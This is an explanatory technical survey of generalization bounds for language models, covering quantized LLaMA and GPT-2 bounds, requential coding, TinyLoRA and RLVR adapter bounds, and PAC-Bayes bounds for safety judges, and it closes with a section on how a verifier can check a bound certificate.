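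For a model fixed in advance, let Zᵢ be its expected loss on token i given the earlier tokens, minus its actual loss on that token. The Z's depend on one another, but each has mean zero given the earlier tokens, so they form a martingale difference sequence. As in Hoeffding's proof, we need to bound the mean of exp(λ(Z₁ + … + Zₘ)). With the first m − 1 tokens fixed, only Zₘ is random, and averaging over it contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²Δ²/8). Repeating this step for Zₘ₋₁ and so on back to the first token gives the same bound as for independent examples, a result known as Azuma's inequality.

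Dividing δ among the possible models as before gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every model h with a code of L(h) bits,

average over i of E[ loss on token i | tokens before i ] ≤ average loss on the m tokens + Δ √( (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

Δ can vary from token to token, in which case the bound uses its root mean square. Lotfi and colleagues made use of this by adding a small layer to the model that picks a separate α for each context.

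If m is nine billion and Δ is 18.8 bits, a margin of two bits allows a compressed model of about 290 million bits, or 2.4 bits per weight for the smallest GPT-2. Ordinary quantization can nearly reach that size. Lotfi and colleagues quantized the published model without retraining it and got a bound of 7.61 bits. Unlike the SubLoRA model, the quantized model still wrote fluent text.

Bounds for Markov chains, which predict each token from a fixed number of preceding ones using a table of counts, provide a baseline for GPT-2's bound of 7.6 bits. The best chain looked at one preceding token and had a bound of 10.5 bits. Longer chains need larger tables, and at four preceding tokens the bound was 22.4 bits, well above that of uniform guessing. The GPT-2 bound therefore certifies that the model has learned more than which words tend to follow each other.

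They then applied the method to publicly available quantized versions of Meta's LLaMA models. The sample was the 1.2 trillion tokens of text used to train another model, Amber.

| Model | Bound at 2 bits per weight | Bound at 4 bits per weight | Top-1 error bound at 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 4.28 | 4.49 | 47.55% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 4.52 | 4.96 | 47.85% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 6.14 | 7.33 | 56.24% |
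| Uniform guessing | 14.97 | 14.97 | 99.99% |

(A shorter table in the paper gives 6.39 for the 70-billion-weight model at 2 bits, but that figure appears to belong to the chat version.)

The bounds get worse as models get larger because the compressed model takes more bits to store while the sample size stays the same. Storing 70 billion weights at 2 bits each adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on top-1 error, compared with 6 points for 7 billion weights. The larger model fits the text better, but not by enough to offset the increase.

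The bounds are valid even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what text the LLaMA models were trained on. The code specifies every weight, so it already accounts for anything the model learned from the sample.

The chat versions of LLaMA2 had slightly worse bounds than the originals, for example 4.54 instead of 4.28 bits for the smallest model at 2 bits per weight. Lotfi and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning for dialogue, which makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. A customer who wants a good chatbot would therefore choose the wrong version by picking the one with the better bound.

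### What a tokenwise bound covers

The left side of the token-level bound is an average over contexts in the training text. For a 500-token news article in that text, the bound covers how well the model would predict a freshly drawn 101st token given the first 100 tokens, a fresh 102nd token given the first 101, and so on. It does not cover new articles. If a context nearly determines the next token, as in the middle of a famous poem, a fresh draw almost always gives the same token, so a model that has memorized the poem scores well.

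Lotfi and colleagues respond that the next token is quite uncertain in most contexts, so memorizing one continuation would not be enough to predict new ones. They used LLaMA2-7B as a stand-in for the true source of the text and found high uncertainty about the next token, even hundreds of tokens into a passage.

They also estimated the left side of the bound for GPT-2 models of different sizes and compared it with published results on other tasks. The estimates had a 97.9% correlation with accuracy and a 99.1% correlation with perplexity, another measure of how well a model predicts text. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only four models. Larger GPT-2 models also do better at almost everything, so almost any two measures of their quality would correlate strongly.

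A simple construction shows how far apart the two kinds of risk can be. A Bloom filter is a compact table that recognizes every item on a list but also accepts a small share of other items. At 8 bits per document, a filter for the first 20 tokens of all eight million OpenWebText documents takes 64 million bits and wrongly accepts about 2% of new documents. Suppose a program combines this filter with a good language model and checks the filter after 20 tokens. If the document passes, the program uses the model's predictions for the remaining tokens. Otherwise, it guesses uniformly.

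Every training document passes the filter, so the program has the same training loss and tokenwise risk as the good model. On 98% of new documents, however, the program is useless after the 20th token. Adding the filter to a 124-million-weight model stored at 4 bits per weight raises the token-level margin by less than 0.2 bits. A document-level bound would reveal this failure, because the filter's 64 million bits are far too many for a sample of eight million documents.

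Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such a program, but a dishonest prover could write one. A tokenwise bound alone doesn't give a verifier a guarantee about new documents.

For some uses, the training contexts are what matter. Biologists who design antibodies, for example, often start from a known amino acid sequence and look for promising changes to it. Lotfi and colleagues trained models on antibody sequences and got bounds as low as 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for uniform guessing.

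### Letting the data grow with the model

Developers usually train larger models on more text. According to the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the best way to use a given computing budget is to train on about 20 tokens per weight, so data and model size should grow together. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how the bounds behave under that rule.

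The number of bits per weight, b, then largely determines the complexity C, which is the length of the code in nats divided by the number of training tokens. For N weights and D tokens,

C = (N/D) · b ln 2 + ln(|K|/δ) / D

The second part is negligible. (K is a grid of 1,000 values for a parameter in the proof, and searching it requires a small union bound.)

Azuma's inequality gives a margin proportional to Δ√C, because it allows for the loss varying across its whole range Δ at every token. The loss usually varies much less. Finzi and colleagues proved a new inequality, in the style of David Freedman's 1975 inequality, that takes the actual variation into account. Its margin is ΔC + Σ√C, where Σ measures the variation. Because C is well below 1, multiplying the large number Δ by C instead of √C makes the Δ term much smaller.

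Calculating Σ would require the true expected loss at each token, which nobody knows. Finzi and colleagues replace that expected loss with the loss that the model's probabilities imply, averaged over all possible next tokens. The replacement depends only on the context and the model, so the proof still holds and anyone with the model and the text can compute Σ.

They also choose α by formula, at about C/(1 + C). Let h be the original model, q its quantized version and sq the smoothed version of q. The bound is then

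R(sq) ≤ R̂(h) + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + ( R̂(q) − R̂(h) )

where R is the tokenwise risk, in nats. Finzi and colleagues work through a typical case with 3 bits per weight, 20 tokens per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000. They round C up to 1/9.

| Term | Source | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Complexity, multiplied by the loss of uniform guessing | 1.22 |
| Σ√C | Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
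| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.47 |
| R̂(q) − R̂(h) | Quantization | 0.10 |
| Total | | 1.8 |

The training loss in such a case is around 2 nats, so the bound on the risk is about 3.8 nats. Bounds become vacuous near 11 nats. The training loss is equivalent to a uniform choice among about 7 options, and the bound guarantees that the risk is equivalent to a choice among at most about 45. With the same C, Azuma's inequality would give a total margin of about 3.2 nats.

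The smoothed model in this example has an α of 0.1, so the guarantee again covers a model that would produce a random token one time in ten.

Finzi and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia's training text and snapshots of the models during training are public, so they could pick the snapshots closest to 20 training tokens per weight. They quantized these to 4 bits per weight and estimated the loss from 10,000 random tokens. They left out the largest model because it didn't quantize properly, and they interpolated between snapshots for the two smallest.

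The bound, the training loss and the loss from quantization all improved with model size. Σ fell as 0.27 + 8337 · N^−0.54, which is about 0.4 for a model with a billion weights. (The worked case assumes 0.1. Using 0.4 would add 0.1 nats to its total.) But at 4 bits per weight, the complexity and smoothing terms add up to about 2 nats for every model, so a larger model cannot bring the margin below that.

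More data per weight would tighten the bound. At 200 tokens per weight, the same two terms add up to only 0.3 nats. Many developers train well past 20 tokens per weight to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

At a fixed 20 tokens per weight, the margin can approach zero only if larger models need fewer bits per weight. Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence of this by estimating how much information models absorb from their training text. Their estimate grows roughly with √N, which would make it smaller than the 4-bit code beyond 20 to 30 billion weights. But the estimate is the difference between two code lengths, not the length of a code from which a decoder could rebuild the model.

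### Requential coding

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a code that does this. Like the estimate, it describes how training produced the weights instead of listing them.

The older version of this idea is prequential coding. The decoder starts with the same untrained model as the sender. The sender compresses the first batch of training text using the model's predictions, the decoder recovers the batch and trains on it, and they repeat this until training ends. The decoder then has the trained model, but it also has an exact copy of the training text, which takes up most of the code. At 4 bits per token and 20 tokens per weight, the code takes 80 bits per weight, while an uncompressed weight takes 32.

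The exact text hardly matters for the quality of the model, since another sample from the same source would have trained it about as well. Requential coding saves bits by letting the model being coded, the student, generate its own training text. A teacher, usually a model of the same design that is training on real text, selects from it. Each step works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches, using a random seed that the decoder also has.
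2. The teacher selects one candidate by a rule that makes the selected batch a random draw from the teacher's own distribution.
3. The sender adds the number of that candidate to the code.
4. The student trains on the selected batch.

The decoder has the same student and seed, so it can regenerate the selected batch from its number and make the same update without the teacher or any real text.

Suppose the student generates "cat" and "dog" equally often, while the teacher would always generate "cat". The teacher takes the first "cat" on the list, which is the second candidate on average, and identifying it takes about one bit. If the student had also generated only "cat", the first candidate would always do. In general, if Q is the teacher's distribution over batches and P the student's, the average message at each step takes at most

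KL(Q‖P) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q‖P)) + 5.21 bits

with the KL divergence in bits. For batches of half a million tokens, the last two terms are negligible. The length of the code is then the total disagreement between teacher and student over the whole of training, and it does not depend directly on the number of weights.

Qiu and colleagues shorten the code further by keeping the teacher close to the student. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps to remove noise. They also occasionally reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real text until it performs as well as before. The student is not updated during this training, so it adds nothing to the code.

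### How the requential bounds compare

For models trained on 20 tokens per weight, the code takes roughly one bit per weight. With GPT-2's vocabulary and Σ at 0.4, the formula of Finzi and colleagues then gives a margin of about 0.7 nats, compared with about 2.2 nats at 4 bits per weight.

Qiu and colleagues compared their bounds with those that 4-bit quantization would give if it lost no accuracy, which no real method achieves. They trained models of up to about a billion weights on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, using 20 tokens per weight. Their bounds were tighter than those from the ideal quantization, and they improved as the models grew.

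They ran the same comparison on OpenWebText with single characters as tokens. For a model with 247 million weights, the margin was 0.26 nats per character. Four bits per weight would give at least 1.1 nats in the same formula, even if quantization were free. (These figures are not comparable with those per token, because a token usually spans several characters and there are only 96 characters to choose from.)

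With the amount of text fixed at two billion tokens, larger models still had lower bounds and lower test losses, whereas the quantization bounds were competitive only for small models. Larger models learn more from each token, so they need fewer selected batches, and therefore shorter codes, to reach a given loss. Averaging the predictions of up to eight models had the same effect, even though it multiplied the number of weights.

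The code also gets longer as a model memorizes its training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass because the growth in code length then outweighed the drop in loss. A quantized copy of the weights would have stayed the same size throughout.

Qiu and colleagues found that, with the smallest models excluded, the number of bits per weight fell as a power of model size at 20 tokens per weight. If this trend continues, the margin will eventually approach zero, but that extrapolates from five models on each dataset, and even the largest is small by current standards. The guarantee is still tokenwise because they use the same theorem as Finzi and colleagues.

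### A code for the student that nobody has written down

As with the compressed image classifiers, the bound may not cover the model in use. A company that has already trained a model by other means would have to use it to train a student model, and the certificate would cover only the student.

Qiu and colleagues calculated the length of the code without producing it. They drew each batch directly from the teacher, trained the student on it and added up the KL divergences. To produce the code, the sender would have to search through about 2^KL candidate batches at each step. At one bit per weight and 20 tokens per weight, a batch of half a million tokens has an average KL divergence of about 26,000 bits, so the search would be infeasible.

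They prove that a code of about this length exists. For a model with 100 million weights, they estimate that the actual length would be within 1% of the calculated length, with 99% probability. This is enough for a scientific claim about generalization if the batches were random draws from the teacher. A verifier who doesn't trust the prover can't assume they were, because the prover could have picked them by hand, and the verifier has no code to decode.

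Smaller messages would make the search feasible. With blocks of 200 tokens, the average KL divergence is about 10 bits, so the sender has to search only about a thousand candidates per block. The other two terms add about 12 bits to each message, for a total of around 2.2 bits per weight. That is still well below 4 bits, and the verifier would have an actual code, although decoding it means repeating the student's training.

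## Bounds for fine-tuned language models

The code for a pretrained language model must describe everything the model learned, which takes about one bit per weight or more. Fine-tuning adapts a pretrained model to a particular task and needs a much shorter code, because the decoder can include the base model, so only the adapter counts toward the code's length. As with the Amazon reviews, each example is separate and many answers are either right or wrong, so the bound needs no smoothing.

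The adapter still has to be very small, because fine-tuning sets are small. At 95% confidence, a margin of ten percentage points allows an adapter of about 14,000 bits with 500,000 prompts, but only 24 bits with 1,000 prompts.

### LoRA and TinyLoRA

For a frozen weight matrix W, the LoRA update that SubLoRA builds on is

W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, the thin matrices A and B together have only r(d + k) entries, where r is the rank. *LoRA* (2021) reports that the method cut the number of trained weights for the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000 without making the model worse. That still leaves 17 million trained weights. Even at rank 1, an adapter for the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 has about three million. At 2 bits each, they take up 400 times the allowance for 500,000 prompts.

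Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller with a method called TinyLoRA. It starts from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits the matrix into simple patterns and ranks them by strength. Let U, Σ and V hold the r strongest patterns. An earlier method, LoRA-XS, trains only a small matrix R with r rows and r columns that recombines them:

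W′ = W + UΣRVᵀ

TinyLoRA replaces R with a weighted sum of u fixed random matrices and trains only the weights v₁, …, vᵤ:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The decoder can compute U, Σ and V from the base model and generate the random matrices from a seed, so the code only has to contain the v's. Several weight matrices can share the same v's. The largest Llama 3 model that Morris and colleagues discuss has 80 layers with seven adapted matrices each, so adapting it takes at least 560 numbers without sharing, but as few as one with sharing.

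They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 math word problems. With reinforcement learning and just 13 trained numbers, or 26 bytes, its accuracy on separate test problems rose from 76% to 91%. (Another table in the paper takes its baseline from other work and puts the untrained model at 88%, so the improvement may be much smaller.)

An encoding of 26 bytes is short enough to give a nonvacuous bound, though Morris and colleagues did not compute one. The 26 bytes are 208 bits, and specifying the length of the code and the choice of learning rate adds about 20 more. If the model also got 91% of the training problems right, the kl form of the bound would limit its error to about 16%, which means an accuracy of at least about 84%. That would certify an improvement over a model with 76% accuracy, but not over one with 88%.

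Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions did much worse with so few numbers, reaching 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a worked solution has to learn all of its wording, because nothing marks which parts matter. In reinforcement learning, the useful information is the reward, which is at most one bit per attempt when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

### A bound for sampled answers

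In July 2026 Zhu and colleagues published the first nonvacuous bounds for language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with a known solution or running tests on generated code. Their bounds are lower limits on accuracy.

Language models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can get the same prompt right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by separating the randomness from the model. Suppose the model gives token t a score s(t). At temperature τ, ordinary sampling picks t with a probability proportional to exp(s(t)/τ). The Gumbel-max trick does the same thing in two steps:

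1. Draw an independent noise value ξ(t) for every token in the vocabulary from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution.
2. Pick the token with the largest value of s(t)/τ + ξ(t).

One can draw all the noise before running the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the adapter, and the usual union bound over adapters applies. For n prompts, k answers per prompt and an adapter code of L bits, with probability at least 1 − δ,

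accuracy on new prompts ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√k) · √( (L ln 2 + 2 ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

In the first bracket, the 1 accounts for the choice of prompts and the 1/√k accounts for the noise. With k = 64 answers per prompt, the noise makes the margin one-eighth larger.

The trick isn't strictly necessary, because a model's average accuracy on a prompt, over all the answers it might give, is already a fixed function of the prompt and the adapter. If someone draws the noise after the adapter is final, Hoeffding's inequality for a single model covers the remaining error. But recorded noise is useful for certificates, because a verifier who uses it with the same arithmetic will get exactly the same answers.

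### Training a large adapter, then certifying a small one

Reinforcement learning gives a model little feedback, since it only learns whether a whole answer was right. This makes it hard to train a tiny adapter directly. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained a large adapter first, which the theorem allows because only the final code counts toward the bound. Their procedure has three stages, all with Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion weights, as the base:

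1. They trained a teacher by reinforcement learning, using a LoRA adapter of rank 64.
2. They trained a student to imitate the teacher, using a TinyLoRA adapter with 16 numbers for each of 249 weight matrices, or 3,984 in total. The student wrote its own answers and the teacher's probabilities provided feedback on every token.
3. They rounded the student's numbers to five levels and compressed them with arithmetic coding.

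The codes include 80 bits for the values of the five levels and 4 bits for the choice of the number of levels from ten options. The table gives the code lengths and the resulting margins at 95% confidence. Each margin includes 2.2 points because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen prompts instead of the full set.

| Task | Prompts | Code length | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
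| Math | 456,285 | 7,726 bits | 10.9 points |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 bits | 7.7 points |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 bits | 8.3 points |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 bits | 6.0 points |

These margins match the gaps of 6 to 11 points that Zhu and colleagues report between the student's accuracy and its bound. The programming and general knowledge codes are shorter because more than 80% of their numbers rounded to the same near-zero level.

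The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy, so the guarantee covers a model that someone might want to use. This is a big improvement on the compressed image classifiers and the SubLoRA language model.

All three stages matter. Without the teacher, the bounds were 15 points worse on average. With a rank-1 LoRA adapter in place of TinyLoRA, they were vacuous at every level of rounding. LoRA also failed with a smaller base model of two billion weights, where its bounds were lower than the base model's accuracy before training. The blog post *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) also reports that rounding to one bit ruined every version, while with finer rounding the penalty for longer code eventually outweighed the gain in accuracy.

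### What the improvement over the base model means

The bounds exceed the base model's accuracy by 9 to 51 points. The largest improvement is on database queries, where the base model got only about 5% right. The model had to put its final query between special tags, and training penalized answers that didn't, so some of this improvement may come from learning the format rather than learning to write better queries.

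The 2.5 million database questions are also less varied than their number suggests, because they cover only 16,583 databases, or about 153 questions per database. The bound applies if new questions come from the same collection. It doesn't guarantee how well the model will handle a company's database that wasn't in the collection, because the sample contains far fewer independent databases than questions.

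Zhu and colleagues also tested each student on the other three tasks. The adapter's code length adds nothing to these bounds, because the adapter was not trained on the prompts for those tasks. Nine of the twelve bounds were above the base model's accuracy. Math training helped most, with a bound on general knowledge 26 points above the base model's accuracy, but training on database queries gave a bound on math 4 points below the base model's accuracy.

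Each of the two training stages ran for 200 steps with 64 prompts per step, so together they used at most 25,600 prompts. At least 94% of the prompts in every sample therefore did not influence the adapter and could have served as an ordinary test set.

### Bounds for safety judges

A safety judge is a model that labels another model's responses as safe or unsafe. Developers use these judges to block harmful outputs or flag them for human review. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) computed bounds for five judges: Llama Guard 3 with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen3Guard with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion.

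Each judge was fine-tuned on four safety benchmarks by supervised learning, and the bound was computed on those training examples. Small adapters work better for the judges than they did for supervised math training, perhaps because a judge only has to learn to produce a label rather than a long solution.

With so few examples, even the scale factors that convert rounded numbers back into weights take up too much space. An adapter with one 2-bit number for each of the 32 layers of Llama Guard 3 8B needs 64 bits for the numbers, but a separate 16-bit scale for each layer adds 512. Lamb and colleagues' variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

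The table gives the ranges over the five judges. All test errors are for the rounded adapters, and the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

| Benchmark | Examples | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Bound, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9–11% | 14–20% | 36–40% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8–12% | 13–20% | 26–31% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 11–12% | 14–28% | 18–32% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14–15% | 16–21% | 17–23% |

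Lamb and colleagues describe the bounds for ordinary LoRA as vacuous in every case, and their tables list all of them as 100%. On BeaverTails, the LoRA codes took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. (By the same formula, the shortest code would give a bound of about 93% if the training error were 15%. That is technically nonvacuous but far worse than a coin flip.)

LoRA-GT had the lowest bound for every judge and benchmark, but it also made the judges less accurate. On BeaverTails its test error was 2 to 7 points higher than ordinary LoRA's, so choosing the judge with the lowest bound would mean choosing a less accurate one. Most of this difference was present before rounding and came from the adapter having so few parameters.

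The best amount of rounding depends on the sample size. Rounding to 2 bits, which limits each number to −1, 0 or 1 times the scale, raised the error on the certification sample by 6.5 points on average, compared with only 0.4 points at 4 bits. Despite the larger error, the shorter 2-bit code gave better bounds on the two small benchmarks, but 4 bits generally gave better bounds on the two large ones.

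They also bounded the Brier risk, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label. This matters if a developer wants to block a response only when the judge is, for example, 90% sure. A judge that always answers 50% has a Brier risk of 0.25. The bounds on BeaverTails were informative, at 0.13 to 0.16, but those on Egida were 0.31 to 0.34, higher than the risk of always answering 50%.

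### Working out the bound for an 80-bit adapter

The 80-bit adapter is small enough to check by hand. Its code first has to state its own length. Lamb and colleagues use Elias delta coding, which takes

⌊log₂ L⌋ + 2⌊log₂(⌊log₂ L⌋ + 1)⌋ + 1 bits

for a code of length L, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For L = 80, this is 6 + 4 + 1 = 11 bits. The total is 91 bits, and multiplying by ln 2 gives 63.1 nats.

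Their bound is a version of Catoni's that holds for all values of its constant at once, which makes it equivalent to binary KL inversion. The confidence term is ln((2 + √(2n))/δ). For the 792 Egida examples and δ = 0.05, it comes to 6.7 nats, so

kl( R̂(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ (63.1 + 6.7) / 792 = 0.088

If the judge mislabels 20% of the examples, the bound on its error rate is 39.6%, the largest value that satisfies the inequality. With the 300,567 BeaverTails examples, the confidence term grows to 9.7 nats, but the right side of the inequality falls to 0.00024 and the bound falls to 20.9%. The same 91 bits therefore add about 20 percentage points to the observed error rate on the small benchmark and less than one on the large one.

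A full certificate needs a few more bits for the random seed, the compression format and the choice of settings. On Egida, these bits raise the bound by one or two percentage points. Lamb and colleagues report a bound of 38.2% for this adapter, whose error on 196 test examples was 14.3%.

The calculation also shows when an adapter lowers the bound. An unadapted judge takes no bits to encode, so if it mislabels 20% of the Egida examples, the bound for a single fixed model is about 24%. To match that, the 80-bit adapter would have to cut the error on those examples to about 8%. On BeaverTails, an improvement of one percentage point is enough. The main results tables compare adapters with one another, not with the original judges, so they don't show whether adapting the judges lowered the bound.

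### What a 17–23% error bound is worth for oversight

BeaverTails (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) contains responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, to prompts that people wrote to provoke harmful answers. More than 70 crowdworkers labeled the responses. About 55% of the labels are "unsafe", so a judge that called everything unsafe would be wrong about 45% of the time. A bound of 17–23% shows that the judges do much better.

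Part of the remaining error comes from the labels. Two crowdworkers agreed on whether a response was safe only 82% of the time. If each made mistakes independently and at the same rate, about 10% of the labels would be wrong, and even a perfect judge would appear to have a 10% error. Lamb and colleagues assume that every response has one correct label, but most responses in BeaverTails have several labels, which can conflict. The bound still holds for how often the judge disagrees with a crowdworker's label, which is not quite the same as how often it misjudges safety.

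The bound counts missed harmful responses and false alarms equally, but a miss usually matters more for oversight. With 55% of responses unsafe, a judge with a 17% error rate could miss up to 31% of the unsafe ones, and a judge with a 23% error rate up to 41%. Computing the bound on the unsafe examples alone would limit the miss rate directly. The margin would hardly grow, because there are about 166,000 such examples.

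A more serious problem is that the examples aren't independent. The full dataset has 333,963 labels but only 99,734 different prompt-response pairs and 16,851 different prompts, so each prompt appears about 20 times on average. As a rough check, counting each prompt as a single example raises the bound for the 80-bit adapter from 21% to about 24%. The bound for Llama Guard 3 8B, which used a longer code of about 530 bits, would rise from 20% to about 27%.

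Changing the model that writes the responses, its settings or the mix of prompts also requires a new bound, so a certificate for Alpaca-7B's responses does not cover a newer model's. Lamb and colleagues point out that recertifying an existing adapter takes only one pass over labeled examples from the new source.

A judge that might miss a third of harmful responses could still be useful for deciding which responses humans should review first, but it would be a poor choice as the only safeguard.

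### Charging for features instead of weights

The bound of Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal for pretrained models also depends only on a small choice. The second network they attach to GPT-2, a sparse autoencoder, has 24,576 possible features and keeps at most 64 at a time. They pick a pool of P features and bound the loss of a version of the model that may use only those. If m is the total number of features, the charge for picking the pool, in nats, is

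P ln(em/P)

This quantity, called the Sparse Semantic Dimension, is an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of possible pools, but a very loose one when the pool is large. For GPT-2, the pool contains 24,399 of the 24,576 features, and the formula gives about 24,600 nats. Listing the 177 missing features instead would take only about 1,050 nats. If the pool contained every feature, only one pool would be possible and the logarithm would be zero, but the formula would give its highest value. The measure is therefore a poor indicator of how sparse the model's features are.

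The published bound for GPT-2 is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing. The penalty for the pool accounts for 7.0 bits of the bound. Using the exact count would reduce the penalty to 1.4 bits and the bound to about 9.3.

Even that penalty is unnecessary in the experiments, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal fixed the pool using 6,250 text sequences before computing the bound on 70,000 others. Hoeffding's inequality for the frozen model alone would give a bound of roughly 7.5 bits. All these figures use a smoothing factor of 0.5, so the certified model would pick half its tokens at random.

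The bound includes a mismatch rate, which is how often the text needs features outside the pool. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal estimate this rate from a sample and leave out the sampling error because it is very small. They are right to do so if the pool is fixed beforehand, because the error then adds less than 0.1 bits. But they also allow choosing the pool on the evaluation sample. The estimate would then have to hold for every possible pool, which by their formula would add about 7 more bits and make the GPT-2 bound vacuous.

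## What a verifier must check and what it costs

So far, the people who computed each bound also chose the prior, collected the sample and trained the model, and they had no reason to cheat. A customer who receives a certificate from a company can't assume that. The certificate for a compression bound has six parts, and each comes with its own condition. (With a Gaussian posterior, the prior replaces the decoder, and the means and standard deviations of the weights replace the code.)

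| Part | What the theorem requires | How to confirm it | Cost | Effect of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder or prior | Nobody used S to choose it | Keep a dated copy from before the draw of S | Storing a few gigabytes | The bound can be false by any amount |
| Sample S | Independent draws from the stated distribution | Have a trusted source draw it | Collecting and labeling n examples | The bound can be false by any amount |
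| Code | It contains every choice that depends on S | Decode it with no other input | From seconds to a full training run | The bound is too low by the missing bits |
| Empirical risk | It is the decoded model's average loss on S | Run the model on all or part of S | One run per example | The error carries over into the bound |
| δ | It covers every attempt, including failed ones | Count the attempts | Almost nothing if attempts are public | The bound fails more often than stated |
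| Final arithmetic | It uses the right formula for the loss and the test | Redo it | Under a second | Depends on the mistake |

### Checking the code by decoding it

The easiest way to check whether a code is complete is to run the decoder on it without access to the internet or other files. If the prover left something out, the decoder can't supply it. A verifier who decoded only the bits that Zhou and colleagues counted would have got a broken neural network, because those bits didn't include the biases and batch normalization parameters.

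The length of the code is then the size of the file, so the verifier doesn't have to audit the compression method. Zhu and colleagues used arithmetic coding for the 3,984 numbers in each adapter. A verifier who prefers simpler software could ask for a plain code with three bits per number, which takes 12,036 bits for any task. The margin would grow from 10.9 to 13.0 percentage points on math and from 7.7 to 12.5 on programming.

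It is unsettled whether a random seed should count toward the code length. Zhu and colleagues treat their seed, 42, as part of the decoder and don't count it, while Lamb and colleagues include the seed in the code. Counting it is safer and adds few bits, since 42 takes 10 bits in the Elias delta code. If a prover secretly tried a million seeds and presented the best one as fixed, the code would be about 20 bits too short. Adding those bits would barely change the bound for a 7,726-bit adapter, but it would raise the bound for the 80-bit safety judge on the 792 Egida examples from 39.6% to about 41.6%.

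The same rule applies to prompts. Lamb and colleagues point out that an instruction written before anyone saw S can go into the decoder without adding to the code length, but one chosen by looking at S must go into the code. A 600-character instruction takes 4,800 bits uncompressed, 60 times the size of that judge's adapter.

An honest prover can also fail the check if the prover and verifier use different software libraries. TinyLoRA builds its update from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix, which determines the patterns only up to sign. Two libraries can return opposite signs, so the same code can produce two different models. The verifier's bound would still be valid, because it applies to whatever model the verifier's decoder builds. Storing the computed patterns in the decoder avoids the problem.

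### Two conditions that leave no trace

The verifier needs evidence from outside the certificate that the prover fixed the decoder without using S, and that S consists of independent draws from the stated distribution. The certificate's files cannot establish either, because a dishonest prover could produce exactly the same files as any honest one by writing the decoder after seeing S, or by picking S out of a larger pool. The outside evidence could be a dated copy of the decoder or a witness to the draw.

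A bound can be far too low if the prior was trained on the sample used to compute it. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST that misclassified 0.07% of its training images and 1.5% of the test images. Suppose a prover presents this network as both prior and posterior, and falsely claims to have trained it without the 30,000 images used for the bound. The KL divergence is then zero, and with δ = 0.025 the formula gives an error bound of 0.16%, about a tenth of the test error.

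For priors trained on part of the data, a trusted source could prevent this by releasing the data in two batches. The prover would get the first batch, submit the prior, and only then get the second.

Filtering can also bias a sample by accident. Lamb and colleagues dropped Egida prompts longer than 5,000 characters and responses longer than 10,000, which removed 12 of 1,000 examples. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but the guarantee then covers only conversations within those limits, and an attacker who knows this might try longer ones.

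The distribution must also match the intended use. The Egida responses come from ten open models, and Lamb and colleagues warn that a bound for the mixture does not transfer to any one of them. If the ten contribute equally, a judge with a 10% overall error rate could be wrong about every response from one model.

Examples that look separate may not be independent, such as questions about the same database in the data Zhu and colleagues used. If each of the 16,583 databases is counted as one example, the margin rises, by a rough check, from 6 points to more than 45, which would lower the guaranteed accuracy from about 56% to about 15%.

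Deliberate selection is worse. If a model solves half of all math problems, a prover can draw 900,000 problems, discard the ones the model gets wrong and present a sample of about 450,000 with no mistakes.

### Base models that may have seen the sample

Bounds for fine-tuned models treat the base model as part of the decoder, so the base model must not depend on S either. It may depend on the distribution, as Lamb and colleagues stress. For example, a judge's base model can learn to recognize unsafe text in general, which makes a short adapter possible, without harming the bound. Training the base model on the examples in S would invalidate the bound.

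Large models train on much of the public internet, so this kind of contamination is a real possibility whenever S is a public dataset. Lamb and colleagues write only that they are "not aware" of their benchmarks being in the base models' training data. Zhu and colleagues combine public datasets, several of which appeared years before their base model, Qwen3.5-4B, came out in February 2026, but do not discuss whether its training data included them.

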